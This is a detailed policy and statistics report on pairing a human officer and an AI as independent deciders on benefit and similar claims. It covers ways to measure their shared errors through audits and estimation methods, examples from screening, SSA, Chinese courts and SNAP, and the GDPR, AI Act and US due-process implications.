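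The Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two radiologists with the AI in June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that recalls have since fallen by 26% and cancer detection has risen by 12%. The increase in detection is uncertain. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) gives an earlier increase, from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also reports 93 cancers among 16,217 women before the change and 154 among 26,629 after it, which is hardly any increase (5.7 to 5.8 per 1,000). The evidence of less work is clearer. Reading time fell by 36%, and a queue of five to six weeks disappeared.

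MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, tests a different design. The AI's score decides whether one or two radiologists read a woman's X-rays, and the radiologists can see the AI's findings as they read.

### When nobody learns the right answer

The London researchers could count the reviewers' mistakes only because they had 39 months of records. At the time of screening, 80 of the 93 wrong decisions would have looked as if the reviewers had correctly dismissed a false alarm. A benefits office often gets no later evidence of whether its decisions were right. If it refuses benefits to a woman who had good cause to resign, nothing that happens afterward will necessarily reveal the mistake. And if the office treats its reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, their error rate is zero by definition.

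It can still find a minimum for the error rate. Suppose a separate team reviews 200 of the year's disputes again, without knowing how the first review ended, and reaches a different answer on 40. On a yes-or-no question, one team must be wrong whenever the two differ, so their error rates on these disputes average at least 10%. The true rate may be much higher, because both teams can make the same mistake. At five readings each, the second reviews add 1,000 readings to the 19,000 in the example.

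The office can also test whether reviewers are biased towards or against the AI, even without knowing which answers are correct. It tells reviewers which answer came from the AI in a random half of the disputes and hides this in the other half. If reviewers side with the AI in 50% of disputes when they don't know the source and 40% when they do, they are deciding partly on the label rather than on the evidence alone. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes about 400 disputes in each half. The test cannot show whether reviewers decide better with the label or without it.

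For disputes where the truth emerged, perhaps because a mechanic's log turned up during an appeal, the office should calculate two error rates, one for cases where the AI was right and one for cases where the officer was. A single rate can look good despite a serious weakness. When the London pairs overruled the AI, they were right 96% of the time, but they still dismissed three-quarters of its correct flags on later cancers. The simulated tie-breakers in *Beyond AI advice* had the opposite imbalance and did better when the AI was right.

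Breast screening is only a partial guide to other decisions. Good-cause disputes are unlikely to be as one-sided as screening arbitrations, in which 93% of the women had no cancer. Reviewers of written claims can also check the AI's reasons more easily. If it relies on a sentence in the second email, they can read that sentence, whereas a box on an X-ray shows only where to look. Checks for forged documents are more like screening. In the earlier example, all but 32 of the 973 disputes concerned honest claims, so reviewers could get used to dismissing flags and miss the few forgeries.

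Screening reviewers can also recall a woman for more tests before anyone makes a diagnosis, an option that many offices lack. Those tests can show that the AI was right even when nobody could see why from the X-ray. An office could add a similar step. If the AI flags a repair invoice as forged and the reviewer can find nothing wrong with it, the reviewer could telephone the garage before deciding. Closing the file at that point would limit the AI to finding forgeries that reviewers can already recognise. Refusing the claim based on the flag alone would be worse, because most of the flagged claimants are honest.

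## Checking the cases on which human and AI agree

Joint errors never reach a full review, and the office's records don't identify them as errors. In the original example of 10,000 claims, they make up 100 of the 190 wrong decisions. In the example with easy and hard claims, they make up 356 of about 420.

### The trap in counting agreements as correct

An office can overstate its officers' accuracy if it relies only on its review results. It would count the officer as right whenever the officer and the AI agreed, even if both were wrong, and would use the review's decision only when they differed.

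Medical laboratories used the same shortcut, called discrepant analysis, to evaluate new tests. When a laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one, it counts the older test's mistakes as errors by the new one. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites an invented example in which a test that detects 98% of true cases appears to detect only 67.1%. Laboratories therefore used a third test to settle the disagreements, but did not check the cases on which the first two tests agreed.

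Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that this made DNA tests for chlamydia look more accurate than they were, even if the third test was perfect. In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), Hadgu added that a new test should not help establish the truth against which it is measured. In discrepant analysis it does, because its result helps determine which patients get the third test. However, Hawkins and colleagues show that either the original figure or the "resolved" one can be closer to the truth.

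In a worked example from 2007 guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people and disagree on nine. According to a perfect third test, the new test was right about eight of the nine. But both tests are wrong about seven of the people on whom they agree.

| New test | If agreements count as correct | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| People misclassified | 1 | 8 |
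| Sensitivity | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 100% | 99.4% |

The same thing happens in the benefits office. Officers are wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and the AI makes the same mistake on 100 of them. Even with perfect reviews, the office would count only 900 errors and conclude that its officers are 91% accurate instead of 90%. The measured accuracy of both the officers and the AI rises with the number of mistakes they share, so if they shared mistakes on 3.56% of claims, the officers would appear 93.6% accurate.

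The 91% figure would not depend on the quality of the reviews. If reviewers decided each of the 1,800 disputes by tossing a coin, they would side with the officer about 900 times, and the officers would still appear 91% accurate.

Perfect reviews of the disagreements show the difference between the two error rates, because joint errors add equally to both, but not the rates themselves. If, among 10,000 claims, the officer and the AI are each right in 900 disputes, each could be wrong on 9% of claims with no joint errors, or on 20% with 1,100 joint errors. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements. It requires using the best available method of establishing the truth on at least some of the agreements too.

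### How many agreed cases to audit

From the results of an agreed-case audit, the office can estimate the joint error:

*b* = (1 − *D*) × share of audited claims that were wrong

The factor 1 − *D* is needed because the audit covers only agreed claims, while *b* is a share of all claims. The table shows what an office could expect from auditing 500 claims.

| | Independent errors | Easy and hard claims |
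|---|---|---|
| Agreed claims | 8,200 | 8,712 |
| Joint errors among them | 100 | 356 |
| Errors expected in a sample of 500 | 6 | 20 |
| 95% range for *b* if the audit finds that many | 0.4% to 2.1% | 2.1% to 5.3% |

A sample of 500 is therefore just about large enough to tell these two situations apart. At five readings per review, it adds 2,500 readings, or 13%, to the 19,000 in the original example. The audit corrects only a few decisions, but it may reveal a pattern. If four of the six errors involve workers who reported a danger only orally, the office can search its other refusals for similar cases.

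An audit can find no errors even when some agreed claims are wrong. If a share *p* of agreed claims is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/*n* to surgeons as the upper 95% limit on the risk of a complication they have not yet seen, provided *n* is above 30. If an audit of 500 claims finds no errors, the limit is 0.6% of agreed claims. For an audit of 100, it is 3%, or about 250 wrong decisions a year. In the independent example, where 100 claimants a year receive a wrong decision that nobody reviews, an audit of 100 claims would find no errors 29% of the time.

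### What auditors should know

Auditors should not know that the officer and the AI agreed. In the independent example, 98.8% of agreed answers are right, so an auditor who knows they agreed has little reason to look for a maintenance log. The researchers in the Stockholm screening trial suspected a similar effect on their reviewers.

The office can mix audited claims in with the disputed ones and give reviewers the file without the human's or the AI's answer. Reviewers record a provisional view before they see any reasons. For an audited claim, the office should use that view and let reviewers seek missing evidence before they record it.

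Auditing ten claims a week would cover 500 in a 50-week year. The review team in the queueing example already spends 36 of its 40 weekly hours on disputes, so it would need more staff for the audits.

Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter more here than in disputes because real errors are so rare. Suppose auditors are wrong on 5% of the 500 claims. They will find nearly all of the six joint errors but also call about 25 correct decisions wrong, so the joint error will look five times as large as it is. A second auditor can check the 30 or so claims on which the first rejected the decision, which adds 150 readings. If the two auditors' errors are independent, both will reject the decision on about seven claims.

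A second auditor who checks only the decisions that the first auditor rejected will miss any joint errors that the first auditor upheld, just as reviewing only disagreements misses errors that the human and the AI share. The second auditor should therefore also receive some of the upheld decisions, without knowing which are which.

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends choosing auditors who have experience of the work, the respect of their colleagues and the freedom to judge independently. Auditors who report to the officer whose decisions they check may lack that freedom.

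### Sampling risky groups more heavily

Most claims in a simple random sample are ones that almost nobody gets wrong. In the example with easy and hard claims, only 59 of the 500 audited claims would be hard, although nearly all the joint errors are among the hard ones. The office could instead audit 250 easy claims and 250 hard ones.

| | Agreed claims | Joint errors | Errors found, random 500 | Errors found, 250 from each |
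|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7,686 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 1,026 | 353 | 20 | 86 |

The office must then weight each group by its real size. The hard group has an estimated 353 joint errors (86/250 × 1,026), and the easy group adds almost none. Without the weights, applying the overall rate of 86 in 500 to all 8,712 agreed claims would give an estimate of about 1,500. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 65 claims either way, compared with about 150 for a simple random sample of 500. Hawkins and colleagues use the same method in an invented example with 3,000 specimens. They test 200 from each combination of results, 800 in all, and estimate sensitivity as precisely as they would with a simple random sample of about 1,450.

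The low-risk group still needs a reasonably large sample. If the office finds no errors among 250 easy claims, the error rate could be as high as 1.2% by the 3/*n* rule, which would mean about 92 wrong decisions across 7,686 claims.

A real office will not have a list of hard claims, so the gain will be smaller than in this example. It can look for signs of difficulty instead, such as a score close to the AI's threshold, conflicting statements, or a claim that the human and the AI both refused but on different grounds. It may also want to oversample all refusals, because a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful grant.

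Ho and colleagues warn that choosing cases by type can unintentionally concentrate the audit on one sex or ethnic group. Officers may also take more care over the claims they expect auditors to pick and less over the rest. Keeping part of the sample fully random limits both problems. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly sampled 5% of its original decisions for more than 15 years. At that rate, a sample from 8,200 agreed claims would contain 410.

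Waiting for appeals is a poor substitute for checking the cases on which the human and the AI agree. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which errors were about as common in cases that nobody appealed as in all cases.

### Estimating what both missed without an audit

Some statistical methods estimate the joint error from the two deciders' answers without reviewing any agreed negatives. The simplest, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose the office is looking for forged documents. The officer and the AI both find the same 60 forgeries, and each finds another 20 that the other misses.

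The AI found 60 of the officer's 80 forgeries, or 75%. If the AI's chance of finding a forgery does not depend on whether the officer found it, the 20 that only the AI found should be 75% of those the officer missed. The officer then missed about 27, and the AI missed about seven of those as well:

missed by both = found by officer only × found by AI only / found by both = 20 × 20 / 60 ≈ 7

The office must know that the forgeries it has counted are real, so it has to review every claim that either decider flags, including those that both flag, which an ordinary parallel determination does not review.

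The estimate is too low if some forgeries are hard for both the officer and the AI to detect. Suppose each detects 90% of 70 crude forgeries and 20% of 86 skilful ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Both would again detect about 60, and each would detect about 20 that the other missed, but both would miss about 56. The same three counts are therefore consistent with either seven missed forgeries or 56.

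Breast screening suggests how far the method can underestimate missed cancers. The Stockholm trial's totals imply that 227 cancers were found by both the two radiologists and the AI, 23 by the radiologists only and 19 by the AI only. From these numbers, the formula gives just two missed cancers among more than 55,000 women. That is hard to believe given the London study, where 371 of 723 cancers were found only after the original screening, although some of those were not visible at the time and the two populations differ.

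Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, found that screening data often contradict the assumption that the two tests are independent. Their estimators allow the tests' results to be associated, but assume that the association takes the same form in people with and without the disease. To test the equivalent assumption about forged and honest claims, an office would have to audit claims that both deciders had cleared.

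Latent-class methods treat the correct answer as an unknown and estimate it together with the error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, apply two tests to two populations with different disease rates. Each population supplies three independent counts, six in total. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of sick people in each population. These can then be estimated from the counts without knowing who is ill.

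The method assumes that the tests' errors are independent among sick people and among healthy people. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis. They estimated that these tests miss 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% measured in patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The match is encouraging, but it checks only missed cases, and the patients came from the same sanatorium study that supplied one of the two populations.

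For an officer and an AI, assuming independent errors can hide most of the claims that both get wrong. In the example with easy and hard claims, they disagree on 12.9% of claims. A model that assumed independent errors and equal accuracy would estimate each error rate at 6.9% instead of the true 10%, and the joint error rate at 0.5% instead of the true 3.56%. More complex models allow for dependence, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates. It recommends reporting results from several models. An office could use the range of results to decide how large an audit it needs, but should not use it in place of an audit.

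### When the disagreement rate falls

Suppose the disagreement rate in the original example falls from 18% to 13%, or from 36 disputes a week to 26. One such week could be chance, but four in a row almost certainly would not be. The next table shows four possible causes, assuming the review is still wrong on 5% of disputes.

| Cause | Joint error | Final error | Errors in an audit of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
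| Before the fall | 1.0% | 1.9% | 6 |
| The AI's error rate drops to 3.75% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2 |
| Claims become easier, and both err on 7% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 3 |
| Officers copy the AI on 28% of claims | 3.5% | 4.2% | 20 |
| The AI picks up the officers' habits, and both still err on 10% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 20 |

The last four rows have the same number of disputes, so the office can tell the good causes from the bad ones only through the audit. The audit cannot distinguish copying from shared habits, so the office also needs the access logs and planted claims.

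Routine audits are slow to detect a harmful change. With 125 audited claims a quarter, the office would expect between one and two errors before the change and five after a harmful one. If it raised an alarm at five errors, the alarm would be false in about 2% of quarters without a harmful change, but it would catch a harmful change in only 56% of the quarters after one. The office can respond sooner if it watches the disagreement rate every week and orders an extra audit when the rate moves.

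A steady disagreement rate does not prove that the decisions are correct either. Suppose a new law lets workers report a danger verbally, but the officers and the AI keep applying the old rule. Both will wrongly refuse the same claims, so the disagreement rate may stay the same. When the law changes, the office should audit the affected claims without waiting for the rate to change.

### Retraining and updating the AI

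Senior staff study each disputed claim carefully, but their decisions can mislead an AI trained on them alone, because disputed claims are not typical. Suppose 1,000 claimants appear to have earned too little to qualify. The officer and the AI both correctly refuse 980 of them. In the other 20, the AI refuses but the officer disagrees after noticing a payslip in an attachment, and reviewers grant 18. Among the disputes, low recorded earnings are followed by a grant nine times out of ten, so an AI trained only on those cases might start granting claims that it used to refuse correctly.

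If the AI is trained only on disputed claims, it also learns nothing about any kind of claim that it and the officers always get wrong together. Adding the agreed claims as if they were all correct would be worse, because the AI would be trained to repeat the 100 joint errors. A better training set combines disputed claims with audited agreed claims, weighted to match the office's ordinary caseload.

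The office may need to re-estimate the error rates, the joint error and the disagreement rate after any change that can alter the AI's answers, such as a new model, new instructions, a different threshold or a redesigned claim form. A supplier may also update a model without drawing attention to it, so the office should regularly rerun a fixed set of closed claims and check whether the answers have changed.

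When a new version of the AI replaces the old one, the joint error can change by no more than the share of answers that differ. If the new version answers 2% of claims differently, a joint error of 1% can rise to 3% at most. If it answers 0.05% differently, the old baseline is still good enough for most purposes. This limit applies only while the claims and the officers stay the same.

The office can often estimate the new baseline from work it has already done. It has 1,800 reviewed disputes and 500 audited agreements, along with the officers' original answers. It runs the new AI on all of them and counts the errors, weighting each dispute as one claim and each audited agreement as 16.4 claims (8,200 divided by 500). This works only if the office has kept those claims out of the AI's training data. The office must also measure *r* again.

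### Having people decide only a sample

An office that finds few joint errors may wonder whether officers need to decide every claim. It would be cheaper to let the AI decide alone, with blind checks on a random sample. In one version, called prospective benchmarking, an agency that introduces an AI tool sets aside a random group of cases for ordinary human decisions and compares the results. Staff who have worked with the AI for years may look mainly for the problems it usually flags, so the people who decide the sampled cases should include some who learned the job without it.

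*Doctor unveils AI governance test for human parity* (Tarre, 2026) reports a similar proposal by Andrew Rochford, a doctor who founded a technology company. Experts would decide a statistical sample of the AI's cases blind, and the organisation would calculate an agreement score for each class of decision. If the AI repeatedly differed from the experts in one class, people would take over those decisions while the organisation looked for the cause. Cases on which the experts disagreed with each other would show where the criteria are unclear or the decision is unsuitable for automation.

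The weakness of this proposal is that it scores the AI by its agreement with experts. An AI that is more accurate than the experts will differ from them, and one that shares their mistakes will score well. The score can also change even if the AI performs as before. In another example from the FDA, the share of people with a disease falls from 23% to 7%, and the share of the older test's positives that the new test confirms drops from 90.9% to 76.8%, although both tests perform as before. An office checking for forgeries could see a similar drop just because fewer people were submitting them.

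Fully reviewing the whole sample avoids these problems because it measures the AI's errors directly. If the AI is wrong on 10% of 500 claims, reviewers would find about 50 errors and estimate the error rate at between roughly 7% and 13%. This would take 2,500 readings. Reading each claim blind and fully reviewing only the 90 or so disputes would take 950 readings, but would miss about five joint errors.

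In the original example, sampling would leave about 960 wrong decisions, nearly all of them outside the sample, compared with 190 for parallel determinations on every claim. Preventing the other 770 would take about 23 readings per error, which many offices would consider worthwhile. If the AI were wrong on only 1% of claims, parallel determinations would prevent about 35 more errors than sampling, and each would take more than 400 readings to prevent. An office like this could probably prevent more errors by using most of those readings for full reviews of its riskiest claims.

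## Using the design for public decisions about people

When an agency decides thousands of claims for benefits, visas or licences, the result can depend on which officer handles the file. Magesh and colleagues call this "benefits roulette". Parallel determinations can reduce it. Suppose a lenient officer wrongly refuses 5% of entitled claimants and a strict one wrongly refuses 25%. The same AI also decides both officers' claims and wrongly refuses 10% of entitled claimants, independently of either officer, and reviewers are wrong on 5% of disagreements. The final rate of wrongful refusals is 1.2% for the lenient officer's claimants and 4.0% for the strict officer's, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 3.

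There seem to be no published results from an agency that has used the full design for public decisions about people. The closest examples each lack part of it.

| Example | Who decides at first | What prompts a further look | Main difference from a parallel determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick disability determinations, United States | An examiner and usually a medical consultant | The two people disagree, or the examiner cannot grant the claim in full | The AI selects claims but decides none |
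| Sentencing warnings, China | A judge | The sentence is too far from the AI's prediction | The judge can get the AI's help before deciding |
| Food-assistance checks, United States (simulation) | A caseworker | The AI flags a discrepancy, or the case has a high risk score | The AI checks the caseworker's finished work |
| Unemployment claims, Colorado (trial) | An adjudicator | Nothing | The AI drafts questions for the claimant and employer |

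### Social Security's quick determinations

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Under the regulation in SSA's *Making disability determinations* (1987), which the agency has since amended, a state examiner and a medical or psychological consultant normally decide a claim together. SSA's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024) describes a faster route for some claims, which a predictive model selects because they are very likely to succeed and their evidence should be quick to obtain.

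Under SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), a claim moves from the fast route to the regular procedure if the examiner and the consultant can't resolve a disagreement about it. A claim also moves to the regular procedure if the examiner can't grant it in full, so no claim is refused on the fast route.

This resembles escalation, but both deciders are people who consult each other, so their answers are not separate. An examiner who receives a claim by this route also knows that the model rated it a likely grant. A disputed claim gets the ordinary procedure that most claims get, rather than a more thorough one.

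SSA has also relaxed the requirement for a second person. For some years an examiner alone could grant a quick claim, until that exception lapsed on 28 December 2018. SSA's manual *Making the Determination in Compassionate Allowances (CAL) or Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* (2018) tells examiners to send the evidence to a consultant. In January 2025, SSA temporarily let qualified examiners grant some adult claims based on physical impairments without medical review. An agency that adopts parallel determinations should expect the same temptation to cut the second reading when claims pile up.

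Another SSA project came closer to keeping the human and AI answers separate. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated which pending claims were likely to end in an award. The model put about 10% of cases in the likely group, when the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. The agency kept the estimates from adjudicators to avoid prejudicing them, but generally had staff work on the most promising claims first. The estimates did not trigger any reviews. The order of work could also have revealed them, because an adjudicator who knew how the queue worked could guess that a claim near the front had a high score.

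### Chinese courts that flag unusual rulings

Some Chinese courts compare a human decision with a machine's. The Diplomat (2019) describes an "abnormal judgment warning" that alerts a judge's superiors when a ruling differs significantly from those in similar cases, mainly in sentencing. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) explains how a platform in Jiangsu province does this. The platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence, calculates how far the judge's sentence departs from the prediction, and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed limit.

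The same platform recommends similar cases and offers help with sentencing, so the judge may see its suggestions before deciding. Drawing on fieldwork and documents, Luo (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges must justify departures from the predicted sentence to court leaders before they can proceed. An officer in a parallel determination should not have to defend a disagreement with the AI, but a judge who expects a warning can avoid having to do so by choosing the predicted sentence. Luo does not report how many rulings have changed for this reason.

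The comparison also depends on past rulings. If courts have long sentenced one kind of offence too harshly, a fair sentence will differ from the prediction and trigger a warning, while a harsh one will match it and pass without a warning.

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, each court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan, can choose in advance which kinds of case its system flags to a higher court, where a person assesses them. This could supplement parallel determinations by sending sensitive cases for review even when the human and AI decisions agree.

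### A simulation of food-assistance payments

American states administer the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, a state whose overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of its total benefits will have to fund at least 5% of those benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal audit records from 2024 to simulate three ways to check cases before payment.

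In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of error, and staff search the riskiest ones. In AI-based review, a language model compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies. In combined review, staff check the flagged cases first and then search the unflagged ones, both in order of risk.

Instead of using a language model, Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. A reviewer would need five minutes per flag and would correct 80% of the real errors. Searching one category of a case without a flag, such as earned income, would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. The AI would miss income that the applicant never reported, because nothing in the file would reveal it.

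| Method | States brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| AI-based review | 19 |
| Risk-based review | 25 |
| Combined review | 26 |

The 27 "states" include the District of Columbia, the only one that combined review could not bring below the limit. In the 25 that risk-based and combined review could each bring below the limit, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review.

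Much of that saving follows from the assumptions. A reviewer who checks flags gets through 12 an hour and corrects about 7.7 errors. A reviewer who searches unflagged categories gets through six an hour and corrects errors in at most three, even if all six contain one. Chohlas-Wood acknowledged that the assumed workload contributes to the difference and varied the assumptions one at a time. Combined review stayed cheaper in most states where both methods worked, but the number of states that AI-based review could rescue ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect.

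The difference between 19 and 26 matters more for parallel determinations than the cost does. In Massachusetts, the state was still above the limit after AI-based review had found all the errors it could detect. Combined review succeeded because staff also searched cases in which the AI had found nothing wrong. An agency that reviewed only disagreements would miss those errors, so it also needs to audit cases where the human and the AI agree.

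The simulated AI starts from the caseworker's answer, so that answer could sway it, unlike a separate decider. But it can also point to a specific error, such as a wage copied wrongly from a payslip, whereas a separate decider that answers only "deny" doesn't show the reviewer where to look.

The official error rate also leaves out people whom a state wrongly turns away. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that in 2023 states handled nearly half of their food-assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. The simulation does not estimate wrongful denials or delays, and a state could meet the 6% target while both got worse.

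### AI assistance in Colorado

The Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues tested AI on real past unemployment claims. Eight adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for a sample of 200 claims from people who had resigned. In alternate weeks, they used a small language model that suggested topics and drafted questions. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared the questionnaires without knowing how each was produced.

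Questions written with and without the AI showed no clear difference in quality. The AI saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could be chance, and adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions (4.3 instead of 3.8). Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful. Two who said it often suggested topics they would have missed did write better questions with it, but two people are too few to establish much.

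Comparing the AI's questions only with those Colorado had originally sent would have misled the agency. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the AI's unedited questions to the originals, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators were volunteers who may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because they had time and knew that someone was watching. An agency that introduces parallel determinations could be misled in the same way if it compares its error rate with the previous year's. It needs a comparison group of officers who work the old way during the same period.

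The trial measured the quality of questions, not whether anyone decided a claim correctly, so it is not evidence for or against separate decisions. It is still relevant because shared mistakes often begin at the questioning stage. In the forklift case, a good question to the employer could have brought the maintenance log into the file before either the officer or the AI decided the claim.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

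Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

When the human and AI decisions agree, the result is probably outside this rule, because an officer with the power to decide has read the file and reached the same answer as the AI. No refusal can go out unless at least one person has chosen it. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and a separate decision meets that standard far more clearly than clicking "accept".

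The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made token human involvement harder to defend. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An officer who cannot see the AI's answer cannot draw on it, so the ruling favours separate decisions over AI advice.

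The legal position is less clear when the officer grants a claim and the AI's "deny" sends it to review, because the AI's answer alone has then delayed the payment. If the delay costs someone a month's rent, a court might treat the escalation itself as an automated decision with a significant effect. The agency's case would also be weaker if officers copied or guessed the AI's answers, since a court could find that the AI alone had decided those claims. The access logs and planted claims that reveal copying would therefore be useful evidence for either side.

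Claimants lose some safeguards when a decision falls outside Article 22. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision on the basis of contract or consent, it guarantees the person the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the result. National laws that authorise such decisions must include their own safeguards. If the AI and an officer both refuse a claim, the claimant must rely on ordinary rights of appeal.

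The wording of Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including this article, in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 in its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White describes the negotiations that must follow in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations end.

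### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, AI systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine visa, asylum and residence applications. The Act has no general high-risk category for systems used in decisions about ordinary licences. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override the system.

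An officer who never sees the AI's output is strongly protected against automation bias, but can't interpret that output or notice that it has become unreliable. A matching human decision therefore doesn't satisfy the article's oversight requirement by itself, and the agency has to give those tasks to others. Reviewers see the output in disputed cases, and a separate team could monitor the cases where the officer and the AI agree. It is uncertain whether this arrangement is enough, because the article describes what overseers must be able to do but not how to divide the work.

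The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, so one officer and an AI are not enough. The Act does not specify whether "separately" means that neither person may know the other's answer, and both know that the AI has proposed a match. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The rule also does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

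None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for the listed uses, including benefits, visas and biometrics, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

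### Due process in the United States

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man whose disability payments SSA had stopped argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of wrongly depriving someone of it, and the probable value of further safeguards;
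3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Agreement between an officer and an AI does not satisfy this test, because the test concerns the whole procedure, including notice and the chance to respond. A parallel determination can still improve an agency's position on the second factor. In the original example of 10,000 claims, it cuts wrong decisions from 1,000 to 190 but requires 1,800 full reviews. Applying the test involves this kind of comparison, which an agency can't make if it has never measured its joint errors.

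Ho and colleagues go further in *Evaluation as Due Process*, arguing that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process, because nobody can weigh an unmeasured risk of error. Courts have not yet imposed a general duty to evaluate. After Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, with an error rate of 93%, a federal appeals court held that the officials responsible had immunity. The court focused on the wording and timing of the notices rather than on the system's design. Claimants did better in the state courts, and Ho and colleagues read that outcome as a finding that using untested automation violated Michigan's constitution.

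The test also protects some people better than others. Someone who already receives a benefit or holds a licence has a clear interest to defend. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a new applicant for benefits has one, and a foreigner applying for a visa from abroad has almost no claim to one. State agencies must also follow federal rules that reserve benefit determinations for civil servants but do not make clear how much of the work software may do. Having an officer decide every claim separately should make compliance easier to show, but it does not remove that ambiguity.

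### Who answers for the decision, and what the claimant learns

When the officer and the AI both refuse a claim, the agency is legally responsible for the refusal, and the officer can explain it. But managers, not the officer, chose the AI's threshold and decided to leave the maintenance log out of the file. They should answer for those choices so that the officer isn't blamed for the system's design.

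In China, judges can be responsible for rulings they are not entirely free to make. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the country's top judge, Zhang Jun, told the legislature in March that AI must only assist and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. But as Luo describes, a judge may need approval to depart from a prediction.

A claimant whose claim is refused on review can use the fact that the human and the AI disagreed, though one whose claim is granted may not care. In the original example, reviewers are wrong on 5% of disputes, while 1.2% of agreed decisions are wrong. A claimant who loses after a disagreement is therefore about four times as likely to have been wronged as one who loses after the deciders agree, and one of the deciders has already written down the case for granting the claim.

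An agency might worry that telling claimants about the disagreement would encourage hopeless appeals, since 95% of the reviews are right. That is a reason to explain the disagreement properly rather than hide it. The refusal letter could state that the first assessments differed, give the reviewers' reasons and tell the claimant how to obtain both assessments. If the officer and the AI agreed on a refusal, a letter saying "Two independent checks confirmed this decision" would be misleading if they often make the same mistakes.

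Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role when an authority bases a decision that harms them on the output of a listed high-risk system. If the officer and the AI both refuse a claim, the agency would have a weak argument that it based the refusal on the officer's answer alone, because the AI's agreement is the reason no reviewer looked at the claim.

### Payment during a review

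Suppose that 7,000 of the 10,000 claimants are entitled to $300 a week, and that the officer and the AI are each wrong on 10% of claims, whether or not the claimant is entitled. Of the 1,800 disputed claims, 1,260 would then come from people who are entitled and 540 from people who are not. If a review takes a week, withholding payment during the review would delay $378,000 that the agency owes, while paying everyone in dispute would pay out $162,000 that it does not owe.

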